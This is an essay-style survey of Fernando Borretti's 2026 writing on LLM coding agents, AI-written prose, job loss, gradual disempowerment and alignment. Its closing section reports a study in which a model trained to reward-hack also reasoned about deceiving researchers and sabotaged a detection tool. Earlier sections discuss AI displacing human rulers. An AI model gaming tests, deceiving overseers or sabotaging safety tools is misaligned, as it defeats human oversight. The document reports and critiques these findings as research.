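# Fernando Borretti's essays on AI futures, large language models and alignment

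## Borretti's early optimism and his essays on programming and writing with AI

Fernando Borretti (born 1994) is a software engineer and essayist who lives in Australia and publishes on his website and in an email newsletter. During 2026 he went from welcoming artificial intelligence to believing that nobody should build superintelligence. His essays from that year show the change almost month by month, from complaints about AI-written documentation to the question of who would rule once machines did all the work.

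The AI systems he writes about are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, including program code. A coding agent is an LLM that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work to reach a goal that a person sets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do all cognitive work at human level. In his newsletter, Borretti (2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that would be much better than the top humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

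Borretti has spent most of his career building the server side of web applications. His consulting page lists his first skill as "formalization", by which he means turning vague product ideas into concrete software. One client, Harmony Intelligence, makes an AI agent that searches web applications for security holes. Borretti built benchmarks to measure the agent and reviewed its reports to remove false alarms, so he has both tested and used such systems.

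He also designed Austral, a programming language that PLDB's *Austral* page dates to 2018. Austral is for systems software, the low-level programs on which others run. Its "linear types" let the compiler check, before a program runs, that it releases every resource, such as memory or a database connection, and doesn't use one after releasing it. Its other main feature, as Borretti explains in *Design of the Austral Compiler*, is capability-based security, which lets code access files or the network only with explicit permission. This is meant to prevent attacks hidden in third-party libraries.

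### Why he welcomed AI

*The Education of a Doomer*, which Borretti published on 8 September 2026, explains his change of mind, and much of it describes what he used to believe. He had lived most of his life in what he calls the great stagnation, a common name for the slowdown in technological progress since the 1970s. As a teenager he read *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler's book on building things molecule by molecule, *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society that can do so, and *Orion's Arm*, a shared science-fiction setting online. He imagined a near future of thinner screens and cheaper solar panels, and a distant one of mind uploading, interstellar travel and Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to collect its energy). He expected to see none of the distant one unless somebody froze his body and later revived him. When LLMs arrived, it felt within reach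 for the first time in his life. He still wonders what people in 2026 would have had to look forward to if GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not worked.

Borretti's fiction is set in the distant future. *The Epiphany of Gliese 581*, a novella of 26,000 words, follows a linguist, a chemist and a comparative psychologist as they explore the ruins of a dead superintelligence. He drew on *Orion's Arm* and on the novelist David Zindell, who inspired him to call such minds gods. He plotted the expedition's route using a real star catalogue, and the round trip takes 282.6 years.

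Two days after describing his old excitement about AI, Borretti wrote that he had never cared about AI except as a stopgap on the way to transhumanism, the project of using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. The most likely explanation for the apparent inconsistency is that he was much more excited about what AI might bring closer than about AI itself.

He also made optimistic assumptions about jobs, alignment and control. He reasoned that people had automated 99% of the work of 1790 and grown richer, so the much larger economy after AGI would still have something for him to do. He expected alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct accord with what people intend or value, to be a normal engineering problem that experiments could solve, especially because early LLMs seemed so human and could explain morality so well. He took it for granted that people would want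 to stay in charge of AI, so that solving alignment would be enough.

Borretti later needed more precise terms. If the jobs run out, people might live on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. The "permanent underclass", an internet meme that Borretti took up in mid-2026, refers to people who would have no work and no way to rise once AI does all jobs. Intent alignment makes an AI follow its operator's intent, while value alignment makes it follow an impersonal system of values, so an AI with perfect intent alignment could still serve a tyrant. Disempowerment is the loss of human control over the economy, the state and the future, whether or not humans survive. Borretti gave up his hopes for alignment and control as he watched people hand more of their thinking to chatbots and as developers came to rely on reinforcement learning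 (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well instead of having it imitate text.

### Claude plays a text adventure

The earlier essay *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures* dates from Borretti's hopeful period. He went to a hackathon with a long-standing interest in cognitive architectures, programs such as Soar and ACT-R that model a mind as a set of parts: a working memory, a long-term memory and an agenda of tasks. Coding agents seemed to him to be accidental cognitive architectures. Each combines an LLM with a "harness", the ordinary software that feeds the model text, stores its notes and carries out its commands. He wanted to know whether the same model would perform better with a harness based on cognitive science.

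For that he needed a long task that could run unattended, and he chose *Anchorhead*, a horror text adventure by Michael S. Gentry that takes hundreds of turns to win. The player types commands such as "go southeast" and reads what happens. In the simplest harness, Claude, Anthropic's LLM, received the whole history of the game before every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mostly wandered around the map. The larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 solved the first puzzle, a break-in at an estate agent's office. Claude could do this in about 10 turns, and it reached the game's second day after 150 to 200. Borretti had expected the model to get confused as the history grew, but he stopped because of the cost. Around turn 350, each move meant sending more than 40,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge.

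So Borretti cut the history to the last five turns and gave Claude a notebook, a list of lines that it could add to or delete. This reduced usage to about 10,000 tokens a move at turn 500, but Claude played much worse. It fumbled with some garbage cans for about 40 turns before it got into the office, needed about 250 turns to get the keys to the house, and then circled the town writing redundant notes until it reached the turn limit. Borretti also tried a similar harness on a short heist game that Claude had written. Claude never deleted a note in that game, and it kept trying to climb down a well that led nowhere. It changed course only when its latest twenty or so notes were all about the well, and it ran out of turns two moves short of winning.

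Borretti doesn't say how many runs he did, and the second harness changed two things at once, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment. A poster on an interactive fiction forum, in *Letting an LLM play interactive fiction*, took it to mean that a supposedly "super-human" model really struggles with text adventures. That reading was soon outdated. In August 2026, a programmer reported in the LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* that, after four months of work on a harness, Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish a custom game. The harness let the agent draw and update a map, an improvement Borretti had listed but lacked the time to try. It also made the agent state and revise hypotheses. The programmer had adjusted the harness the night before, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the new model and how much from the harness.

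### What limits the gain from AI assistants

In *Human Bottlenecks*, dated 18 May, Borretti (2026) turns to the human user. He starts from the puzzle that models get more capable every year, yet the AI tutors, executive assistants and note-taking systems that people imagine never seem to change anybody's life. He compares this with the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

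Part of his explanation is that most people lack a "serious context of use", a phrase he takes from Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning. The people who want an AI to write their flashcards do not use flashcards, and the people who do use them would gain little. Someone given the ghost of the mathematician John von Neumann as a private tutor would get through one chapter of something and forget about it. Borretti thinks this would probably be rational, because most jobs do not require the topic and there is no prior reason to learn one thing over another. He offers a good test for any such scheme, which is to take a day at work and ask exactly what an AI looking over your shoulder could have done that would have made a difference.

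Borretti finds the rest of the explanation in people's own limits. He has ADHD, and he reports that lists, timers and calendars took him from zero to "kind of functional" and then stopped helping until stimulant medicine removed the original limit. He cites Liebig's law of the minimum, which says that a plant's growth depends on its scarcest nutrient, so adding more of the others does nothing. He thinks intelligence can limit people in the same way. He argues that no harness can turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5, and he doubts that any harness could give a human 30 extra IQ points unless the AI did all the thinking, "at which point, what use is the human?" Knowledge is another limit. People who lack it write poor prompts, but they also do not see why the question matters, cannot judge the answer, and never think to ask. Claude Shannon laid the foundations of digital computing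 because he remembered Boolean algebra, an obscure branch of logic, and saw that hardware could implement it. Borretti concludes that the returns to education have gone up, since educated people stand to gain more from AI.

Borretti supports this almost entirely with introspection and with examples from hobbies and self-improvement, where it is easy to find people without a purpose. Paid programming looks different. In February 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher argued that the bottleneck was code review, because agents produce changes faster than people can check them. One open-source project, Pi, automatically closes submissions unless they come from trusted contributors. This kind of bottleneck is in a procedure, which people can change, and Ronacher went on to consider having machines do the reviewing.

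Borretti's aside about the AI doing all the thinking supports the same conclusion. The limits in *Human Bottlenecks* apply only to how much AI can add to a person. They don't limit what AI can do once the person is no longer involved, which is the case that came to worry him.

### Writing as thinking

The angriest of these essays, *Human Routers of Machine Words* (Borretti, 2026), followed less than four weeks later. In it, Borretti attacks people who publish text that an AI wrote for them. He feels tricked by them, holds them in contempt and blocks them on sight. He answers a defence he often meets, "the ideas are mine, the writing is the AI's", with an argument about what writing is for.

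He begins by pointing out that nobody else can check this, because readers can inspect only the text. If the text is bad, its author can always say that the idea was good and the AI failed to convey it, much as some people say they are clever but do badly in tests.

Borretti then argues that "the writing is the thinking", because ideas are not finished before they are written down. He expects that a brain scanner able to read thoughts directly would find a contradictory mess of memory, feeling and intuition, with nothing in it like a sentence of logic. Writing for another mind forces a person to make the mess definite, and some of the ideas turn out to be incomplete or to contradict each other. These failures show the writer which ideas to drop and how to repair the rest. He quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, on writing "because" and discovering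 that no reason follows. His own example is a programming language as fast as C and as dynamic as Lisp, which anyone can imagine, but whoever tries to design it finds that the goals conflict and has to choose between them.

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti added a reply to people who compare AI writing with calculators. He thinks people can move up to harder work when a machine takes over arithmetic, but that there is nothing above writing to move up to.

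Writing with AI also makes more work for readers. An AI given incoherent notes will join them into something that looks coherent, so the reader has to test every "because" and "therefore" that the author should have tested. Borretti says none of this depends on whether AI can really think. He would object even if it wrote well, partly because the same voice would then appear everywhere under different names.

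Borretti's point about checking proves less than he wants. Readers have no reason to give credit for ideas that never reached the page, but the author may still have had them. His argument about how ideas form is much better, though his own example shows that prose is not essential to it. Designing a programming language exposes a bad idea just as well, and so does a proof on a blackboard or an argument with a critical colleague. People need only put the idea into a form definite enough for its flaws to show. Someone who has done that loses little by letting an AI write the sentences, while someone who has typed only a few loose bullet points has handed over most of the thinking, as Borretti says. He assumes that the second person is the typical user of AI writing. He may be right, but his evidence is what he has come across himself: project descriptions, code contributions, and a paper against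 the use of LLMs in mathematics that he judged to be AI-written.

Imminent's *the third language* discusses a different defence of the AI-assisted author, from the philosopher David J. Gunkel. He argues that authors never created anything from nothing but work like DJs, selecting and reconfiguring existing material, which narrows the gap between human writing and machine generation. This is a fair point about originality, and it supports someone who reads ten AI drafts, discards nine and reworks the last, but not someone who publishes the first draft unread. Selecting well also takes the judgement that Borretti thinks people acquire by writing.

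### Skill and expertise in programming

Borretti makes the same complaint about code. In *The Education of a Doomer* he grants that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code may have raised productivity while making programs messier, but he objects to their effect on programmers. He writes that prompting is not a skill, or is at least a much shallower one than software engineering, so the work still produces software but no longer improves the person doing it. Programmers used to talk about compilers, type systems and logic, and now they talk about prompts and harnesses. He later argued that this loss of community also makes private study rarer. Borretti enjoyed the older discussions himself, and in *How Austral's Linear Type Checker Works* he walks readers through the 600 lines of code that enforce his language's central rule.

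Other programmers agree with him about how expertise forms but draw a more optimistic conclusion. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, wrote that experts rely on intuition from long hours of debugging and fixing live systems, and that nobody can turn this intuition into a list of rules. Since the effects of bad architecture take months or years to appear, he expects teams that stop reading and writing code to end up with software they cannot maintain. Real expertise therefore keeps its value. Aslanyan (2026) made the same point in the subtitle of *The State of AI and Software Engineering*, which says that code is cheaper and expertise more valuable, and Borretti said much the same about education in general in May. The two claims are compatible because people who already have the expertise can profit from AI while the work that used to produce their successors disappears.

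D. Richard Hipp, who created the database SQLite, doubts that anything so drastic is going on. Willison (2026) quotes him on the arrival of SQL, a language that let companies search their data with short specifications instead of the long programs they had paid COBOL programmers to write. The programmers did not go away, and their job "changed a little bit". The comparison is weakened by how much there is to learn in SQL. People spend years learning to make queries fast, and Borretti sells that skill. He claims that prompting has no comparable skill to master, and whether Hipp's analogy holds depends on whether Borretti is right.

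*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment from early 2026 by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, done at Anthropic, offers some evidence on the question. The 52 participants were mostly junior programmers who knew Python but had not used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They did coding exercises with the library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

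This supports Borretti on learning, since programmers who had an AI assistant learned less from the same task and did not save much time. It fits less well with his view of prompting. Those who delegated the coding to the AI tended to score below 40%, while those who used it to ask conceptual questions or get explanations scored 65% or more, about as well as people with no AI. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Even so, scores differed more by how people used the assistant than by whether they had one. The experiment also covered only one short session with a chat assistant, so it does not show how several years of directing coding agents would affect expertise.

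### Taking AI Seriously

On 15 November Borretti criticised the whole genre of advice to which Nedelcu, Aslanyan and Hipp contribute. His newsletter post *Taking AI Seriously* opens with a timeline of what programmers have told each other about living with AI. First they said that tab completion was useful, but a human had to know the rest of the program. Then they said that agents were useful but wrote a lot of bad code, which a human had to rework, and later that a human only had to review it. Now they say that code was never the hard part, and that what counts is the tacit knowledge of talking to the customer. Borretti adds two entries from an imagined future. In the first, writing code by hand is malpractice, and in the second, an AI turns the specification straight into low-level machine instructions every morning. He argues that people who give such advice assume, usually without saying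 so, that the technology will stay as it was when they wrote. He compares them to the propagandists of a state losing a war, who report heroic victories closer and closer to the capital.

Borretti sees the same failure in company leaders. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says that superintelligence is near and will be great for jobs, commentators reply that he does not really believe in superintelligence. Borretti agrees with them, because it is hard to believe both that an intelligence explosion is imminent and that the world will stay the same.

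The fact that people abandoned earlier positions does not prove that they will abandon the next one, and advice that is good for only a year can still be useful that year. But a student deciding whether to spend ten years becoming an expert needs a forecast, and Nedelcu's remarks about intuition describe what AI lacked in September 2026. Borretti's own advice from May also belongs on the timeline. He wrote that education is worth more than before because educated people gain more from AI, but this holds only while AI needs somebody to direct it.

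## The argument of summer 2026 that AI would strip workers, the rich and governments of power

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), Borretti argued that once AI needs nobody to direct it, everyone loses power, including the people who own the AI. He was answering a common reaction to the underclass meme, which is to get rich or join a big AI company while there is still time. He thinks that neither property nor shares in Anthropic or OpenAI will help, and that billionaires will lose power like everyone else.

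By February, Scott Alexander had told the same anxious people to relax, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He expects AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, with only a "tiny shoreline" of futures in between where a few oligarchs take everything. Even in those futures, he jokes, the worst case is owning a moon in one of the galaxies of Anthropic head Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Both writers think the scramble for money is a mistake, Alexander because people won't need the money and Borretti because it won't protect them.

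Borretti's argument assumes that AI will be able to do all cognitive and physical work at least as well as humans, and more cheaply. He says he can't prove that this will happen, though he finds it absurd to think that it can't. If it does, he expects companies to replace their workers, the state to dispossess the owners, and AI to displace the people who run the state.

### An economy without workers

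Borretti describes society in 2036, or more likely earlier, as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the base do all economic activity. The state at the top has a monopoly on violence, so it enforces property rights and can redefine them. A very thin layer of shareholders sits between them, some of whom still call themselves chief executives although AIs run their companies. Everyone else is outside the pyramid. A few people might still earn money by putting a human face on a service, or as doctors who take the legal blame for an AI's mistakes, but they have no career to advance in.

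Borretti argues that companies could still sell things if nobody earned a wage, because the state can act as the heart of the economy. The state buys missiles from Raytheon, the American arms maker, whose payments pass down to factories, smelters, mines and transport companies, all run by AIs. It taxes this activity and pays out welfare, which the unemployed spend on food and rent. The accounting works, because wages are only one way of giving people money to spend, but the government would then decide nearly everybody's income.

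The word "cheaper" in the premise is imprecise. If AI costs less than people at today's wages, people can still offer to work for less. They lose their livelihood only if AI also costs less than the lowest wage they can live on.

### Comparative advantage

Borretti admits that an economy in which humans keep productive niches might outperform one that AIs run alone, because of comparative advantage, and he invites anyone who can argue this rigorously to do so. The idea comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

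Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both tasks, but each room it cleans means ten fewer reports, compared with one fewer when the person cleans. If machines are scarce and an hour of machine time costs $200, cleaning a room by machine costs $20. The machine's owner is better off keeping it on reports and hiring a person to clean for anything less than $20 a room. A person who needs $5 an hour to cover food, rent and energy can live comfortably on a wage just below $20.

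If companies then build more machines until an hour of machine time costs $20, nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, because each room the machine cleans means ten fewer reports. The most a person can earn per hour is the price of a machine hour divided by the number of hours they need to match an hour of the machine's work at their best task. In this example, a person can earn a living as long as machine time costs at least $50 an hour.

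The cost of living may fall as well, since machines would make many things cheaper. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, objected that comparative advantage doesn't work if humans and AIs both need some basic resource, such as energy. Both sides would still gain from trade, but if data centres bid up the price of land and electricity, a person's share of the gain may not be enough to live on. The countries in Ricardo's example also couldn't manufacture extra workers, whereas companies can keep building machines as long as each new one is profitable.

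So people can keep their jobs and good wages even after machines become better at everything, while something, perhaps a shortage of chips or power, limits the number of machines. I doubt this is the rigorous case for human work that Borretti was asking for, because it depends on a shortage that every AI company is trying to end.

### Strikes, votes and universal basic income

Workers might have no power even if they earned good wages. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, which was online by late July, that ordinary people can veto a political order today because it depends on their work. Truck drivers can strike, police can let a protest bring down the government, and soldiers can mutiny. If AIs do all of this work, people lose that veto because they have no work to withhold.

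Borretti tests the claim against an optimistic forecast by Alex Imas, who expects employment to move into a "relational sector" of teachers, therapists, personal chefs and others whose customers want a human being. Borretti accepts that these jobs would exist, but argues that nothing would happen if all the podcasters in the world went on strike. Podcasters are an easy example, since Imas also lists nurses and childcare workers, whose strikes do hurt people. On Borretti's premise, though, an AI could take over the nursing, and patients would lose only the company of a human nurse.

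Borretti wasn't convinced by his own first draft, so he tried to define power exactly. In his final version, a group has power if and only if it can coordinate and can use either violence or its work against the state. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they couldn't coordinate because they were illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens could read and had modern communications, but the state watched and censored every channel. Modern voters work and can coordinate. AI would take away their work and, through cheap drones, any hope of winning by force. It would also make coordination much harder, because a government could assign a superhuman intelligence analyst to every person.

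Countries haven't become more authoritarian as they have moved from factories to offices, though one might expect them to if work is what gives people power. Borretti responds that services make up about 80% of France's economy, but the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. In his view, office workers free-ride on the power of truck drivers and dockers. He doesn't much like this answer because it is hard to falsify. If it is right, democracies could look healthy until machines take the last vital job.

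His own essay contains a better counterexample. He lists five reasons why powerful AI might arrive without the outcome he fears, and ranks the strength of existing institutions as the most likely. He notes that retired people have no jobs yet are the most powerful group in every Western country. This contradicts the formula as he wrote it. He could reply that pensioners free-ride too, since the people who do the work have parents and expect to grow old themselves. That reply would save the formula but concede that people can keep power for a long time through the goodwill and self-interest of others.

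The same considerations apply to universal basic income (UBI). In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti asks why a state would pay it to people with neither economic nor political power. One answer is that it would be cheap: if a basic income takes 20% of national output, and the economy then grows tenfold while the payment stays the same, it takes 2%. A little kindness or fear of riots would then be enough to keep a government paying. This is less reassuring in a war, when the government might want every power station for its weapons. Recipients would also have no way to restore the payment if the government cut it.

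Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since much of their revenue doesn't depend on their citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits and little political say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. All of these countries still need workers, so the comparison is inconclusive. But it suggests that a state may keep paying people it doesn't need, and that the payments don't lead to political rights. Borretti would still call the Gulf arrangement disempowerment.

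His French example also implies a more hopeful possibility that he doesn't pursue. If a few truck drivers can hold up a whole country, people will have leverage until quite late in the process, and they could use it to demand shares in the machines. But that would make them owners, and Borretti thinks owners will lose power too.

### Why owners might lose their property

In the pyramid, the machines do the work and the state is needed to keep the peace, but Borretti can find no reason for the shareholders to be there. The old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but AIs can both plan and fight wars, and officials who want something done can ask the AIs directly.

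He then imagines a war in which the state needs the owners' planes and factories. The owners complain and sue, but the state, fighting for its existence, arrests them and takes their shares. Nobody stops this, because the owners have no army and the public already hates them. Of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Borretti asks, "How many divisions does he have?" The next morning, the AI that runs Raytheon has a board of generals and members of Congress. Because it is aligned, it obeys the new board and goes back to building missiles.

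The usual objection is that states that respect property do better than states that steal it. Borretti accepts this for the present, when wealth comes from people who will work less if they expect the state to take the proceeds. AIs need no such incentive. He compares them to bees, which go back to making honey after the beekeeper has taken it. This is a good answer, but it covers only the running of existing companies. While people still decide which new companies to fund, a government that seizes one firm deters future investors. It could seize companies without economic harm only once AI had taken over investment too, which Borretti's premise does include.

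Borretti says the crux is how much political power the rich have. He had made his case in *On Vulgar Materialism*, which he dates to 21 June. In 1914, people said that a European war would be ruinous and that the moneyed classes would never allow it. The war was ruinous but happened anyway, because the Tsar, the Kaiser and the Emperor were in control. People said the same about Russia's oligarchs before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the oligarchs depend on Putin's favour and couldn't stop him. Pfizer can spend billions on a drug trial and lose it all when an American regulator rejects the drug. Borretti grants that some lobbying works, citing the advertising of prescription drugs to the American public, but says companies have no veto over the state.

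An article from CEPR, a network of economists, supports him on 1914. It describes all the decision makers as players in a contest for power, in which total losses exceed total gains, rather than in the mutually profitable game of commerce. An older tradition blames the war on economics. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Did inequality cause the First World War?*, argues against a recent version, which holds that domestic inequality was perhaps the most important of the deep causes because it pushed capital to seek outlets abroad. Even if that version were right, it would show only that the interests of the rich helped cause the war, not that the rich could have called it off, which is the power they would need to resist expropriation.

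The weak point in the argument is Borretti's explanation of why money buys so little influence. Borretti says a billionaire who wants to change policy has to hire people to write proposals and argue for them, and for every person who will do this well and faithfully, a hundred will waste the money. Finding the good ones takes so much effort that most political giving achieves nothing. But competent and obedient AI would solve this problem, because an owner could buy a faithful policy analyst and run ten thousand copies. Rudolf Laine, one of the writers whom Astral Codex Ten credits with inspiring the underclass meme, has argued that capital will matter more after AGI, and Borretti's explanation gives a reason to think so. In a democracy, owners who can buy effective persuasion might get their own people elected long before a general considered arresting them.

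Borretti would presumably answer that persuasion is no use against soldiers. Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, expects the tech titans to keep their power anyway, and everyone else to compete for their favour as people did in the kingdoms that followed Rome. But the strongmen who received land in those kingdoms had military power, which Borretti says the titans lack. The titans are more like Rome's senators, who had spent centuries turning free farmers into dependent tenants. By the eighth century, soldiers and bishops had replaced the senators as the rulers of western Europe.

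It is also unclear what the state would gain. Borretti says that nothing material changes when the shares change hands, since the same AIs go on doing the same jobs. A government at war can requisition factories and leave the owners their dividends, as the United States mostly did in the Second World War. His argument therefore shows that owners would keep their wealth only as long as the state let them, but not that the state would take it. The first point is enough to undermine Alexander's joke about the moon.

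### Why rulers might give way to AI

Borretti expects politicians and generals to lose control too, because they are slow. They sleep for eight hours, know a fraction of what the AIs know, and need food, sunlight and company. A superhuman AI could organise a counter-attack before anybody had woken the president. He therefore expects states that leave more decisions to AI to defeat states that leave fewer, and compares their advantage to that of radio over messengers on bicycles. In the end, the humans' role is only ceremonial. The AIs give them a report and a list of options, and can predict every word of their reply.

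Borretti's answer to why people would abolish themselves like this is that natural selection doesn't need a reason, and not all states survive. He says humans might survive too, but more like "mice living in the walls of some gigantic factory" than like the people running it.

Borretti's radio example proves less than he wants, because radio made human commanders faster without replacing them. A government could delegate decisions where speed matters a great deal, such as shooting down missiles, and keep those where it matters much less, such as whether to go to war or what to accept in a peace treaty. Control over the list of options is more worrying than speed, because whoever writes the list can settle the outcome, even when the government is slow and careful.

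Selection also works only if the losers disappear, and states now rarely do. Deterrence protects weak states as well as strong ones. According to the CEPR article, it prevented a great war in 1909 and 1912 but failed in 1914. Still, governments can all lose control in peacetime if each hands decisions to AI for fear that its rival will.

Borretti answers the objection that democracies have generally beaten autocracies by saying that until now all the competitors have been human. He imagines a democracy of great apes against an autocracy of humans, and says the humans would win whatever constitution the apes adopted. The comparison is unfair because the democracy would have superhuman AI of its own. It would be at a disadvantage only to the extent that consulting its citizens slowed it down or led it to reject good advice. This could be a serious handicap, but it is much smaller than the gap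 between humans and apes.

The two parts of the story also depend differently on whether the AI is obedient. The seizure works only if Raytheon's AI obeys the right people, since an AI loyal to the old shareholders might stop production or hide the designs. Borretti assumes that it will follow whoever holds the legal title, or that the state will get control of it by force. The generals would lose power even without an obedient AI, since a rebellious one would remove them even sooner. Their displacement is less certain if the AI is obedient. An AI that reliably followed its operators' intent would give them honest options and hand back control when asked, so they could reverse the delegation, though they might lose a war by doing so. Borretti doubts that alignment would help much, for reasons that go beyond competition.

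The result is bad for the owners in most cases. If the AIs obey the state, it can dispossess the owners, and if the AIs obey nobody, both the owners and the state lose everything. The owners are safe only if the AIs obey them and can also hold off the army. Borretti rules this out by saying that no state would let a company have autonomous weapons, just as none lets a company have nuclear ones. But states buy their weapons from companies, and he doesn't discuss the possibility that a company whose AI runs a state's army could still give the orders.

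Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but their argument doesn't depend on war or expropriation. They argued that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. As organisations replace people with AI to stay competitive, this dependence weakens, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others. Workers who lose their income, for instance, also lose means of influencing politics, while companies that prosper from AI can lobby for laws that suit them. This can happen without any AI plotting against people. In this account money influences the state, whereas Borretti places the state above the rich. A reader who thinks he underestimates billionaires can therefore reject his story about Raytheon and still expect most people to lose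 influence.

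## Alignment, loss of control and the case against building superintelligence

Borretti thinks "alignment" has become a thought-terminating cliché, a stock phrase that ends a discussion without settling it. He wrote *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (18 August 2026) in reply to the many people who would answer his forecast by saying that a properly aligned AI would never let it happen.

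According to Borretti, many people who build AI or work on its safety plan to solve alignment, build a superintelligence, and let it take over the world for our benefit. Their model is often the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's novels where benevolent machines run everything while humans play. If someone asks whether people would be powerless, supporters reply that an aligned AI would care about human agency, so an AI that left people powerless wouldn't be aligned. If someone points to a flaw in the utopia, they reply that the AI will be smarter than the critic and will have fixed it. Borretti says nobody could refute this. He compares it to claiming that politics only needs the right totalitarian dictator, who would choose the right successor, who would do the same, and so on forever. People would laugh at that claim, yet they accept it when the dictator is an AI. This makes him suspect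 that the concept of an aligned superintelligence is incoherent.

### Is the concept incoherent?

Borretti shows that people use the word "aligned" carelessly, but not that the concept is incoherent. If "aligned" means "certain to turn out well", then aligned superintelligence turns out well by definition, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone can build it and recognise it in advance. Similarly, an engineer who defines a safe bridge as one that never collapses, and calls every collapsed bridge unsafe, hasn't contradicted himself, but he also hasn't said whether he can build a safe one.

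To show incoherence, he would need two requirements that conflict, and his essay contains a possible pair. Machines that run the world could prevent every human mistake, but to respect human agency they would have to allow some. An AI could strike a balance, as parents do, but people promise too much if they say it will prevent every mistake when asked about suffering and that it will respect agency when asked about freedom. The comparison with a dictator also has some force, because people who have handed all power to either one can't take it back if they chose badly. The two differ in that developers can test copies of an AI, which nobody can do with a dictator, and an AI needn't die and pass its power to an heir.

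Narrower definitions leave less room for the evasion. If "alignment" means only intent alignment, nobody can dismiss a tyrant's obedient AI as "not real alignment". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved without requiring perfect motives or a guarantee that people will never lose control later. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) requires only behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost always, because it holds that complete control of powerful AGI agents is impossible even in principle. Borretti had used a narrow sense earlier in the summer, when he imagined an aligned superintelligence that takes over and imposes a "permanent utilitarian dystopia".

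Not everyone in the field uses alignment to avoid politics, either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that preparing for AGI means more than aligning it, and that people can't always leave the remaining problems to future AIs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a charge similar to Borretti's against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

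### Would a greater mind serve people?

Borretti gave a more substantial reason for doubt in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He asked readers to imagine a machine so far beyond people that it can predict their conversation as easily as the orbits of the planets. He thinks such a machine would see its built-in obligations to humans the way a person with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder sees their compulsions, as an injury to repair, and that it would have somebody to blame for the injury.

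This argument attributes human motives, such as boredom and wounded pride, to the machine. People have these motives because their ancestors lived among rivals, and training need not produce them in a machine, however intelligent it is. The comparison with compulsions also assumes what Borretti needs to prove. Compulsions torment people because they conflict with their other desires. Parents' love for a baby is just as ingrained, but few parents want to be rid of it, even though a baby can't offer them intellectual company. If an AI wanted above all to serve people, serving them would not frustrate any deeper wish.

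A better version of his argument would start from the training data. LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of servants who resent their masters, so they might learn the resentment too. Obedience could also have drawbacks. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning that they do what ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. In one version, these humans never develop a theory of infectious disease and are helpless when an epidemic comes. The story makes it easy to imagine a greater mind serving a lesser one, but it also suggests that the service could waste most of what the greater mind might have done.

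### Reinforcement learning and misalignment

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti gives a reason that experiments can test. The early LLMs that had made him hopeful were also too weak to do much harm. Since about 2024, he says, companies have relied mainly on RL to improve capabilities. He thinks RL agents behave just as Yudkowsky warned, and that RL "scrambles their brains in pursuit of reward". The models have become harder to understand, their prose has got worse, and serious incidents have become more common. Borretti concludes that capabilities are growing far faster than anyone's ability to control them.

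In RL, a program often scores the model's code by running tests on it. If the model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that behavior too.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether the damage from reward hacking spreads to other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program quit early with the code that signals success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to deceive them. When asked to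 work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

This is good evidence for Borretti's view, and the last result is especially worrying because a company that tested the model only in conversations would think it had fixed the problem. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, yet its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. People make odd, useful discoveries like this when they treat alignment as an engineering problem. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks, so their figures don't show how often normal training goes wrong.

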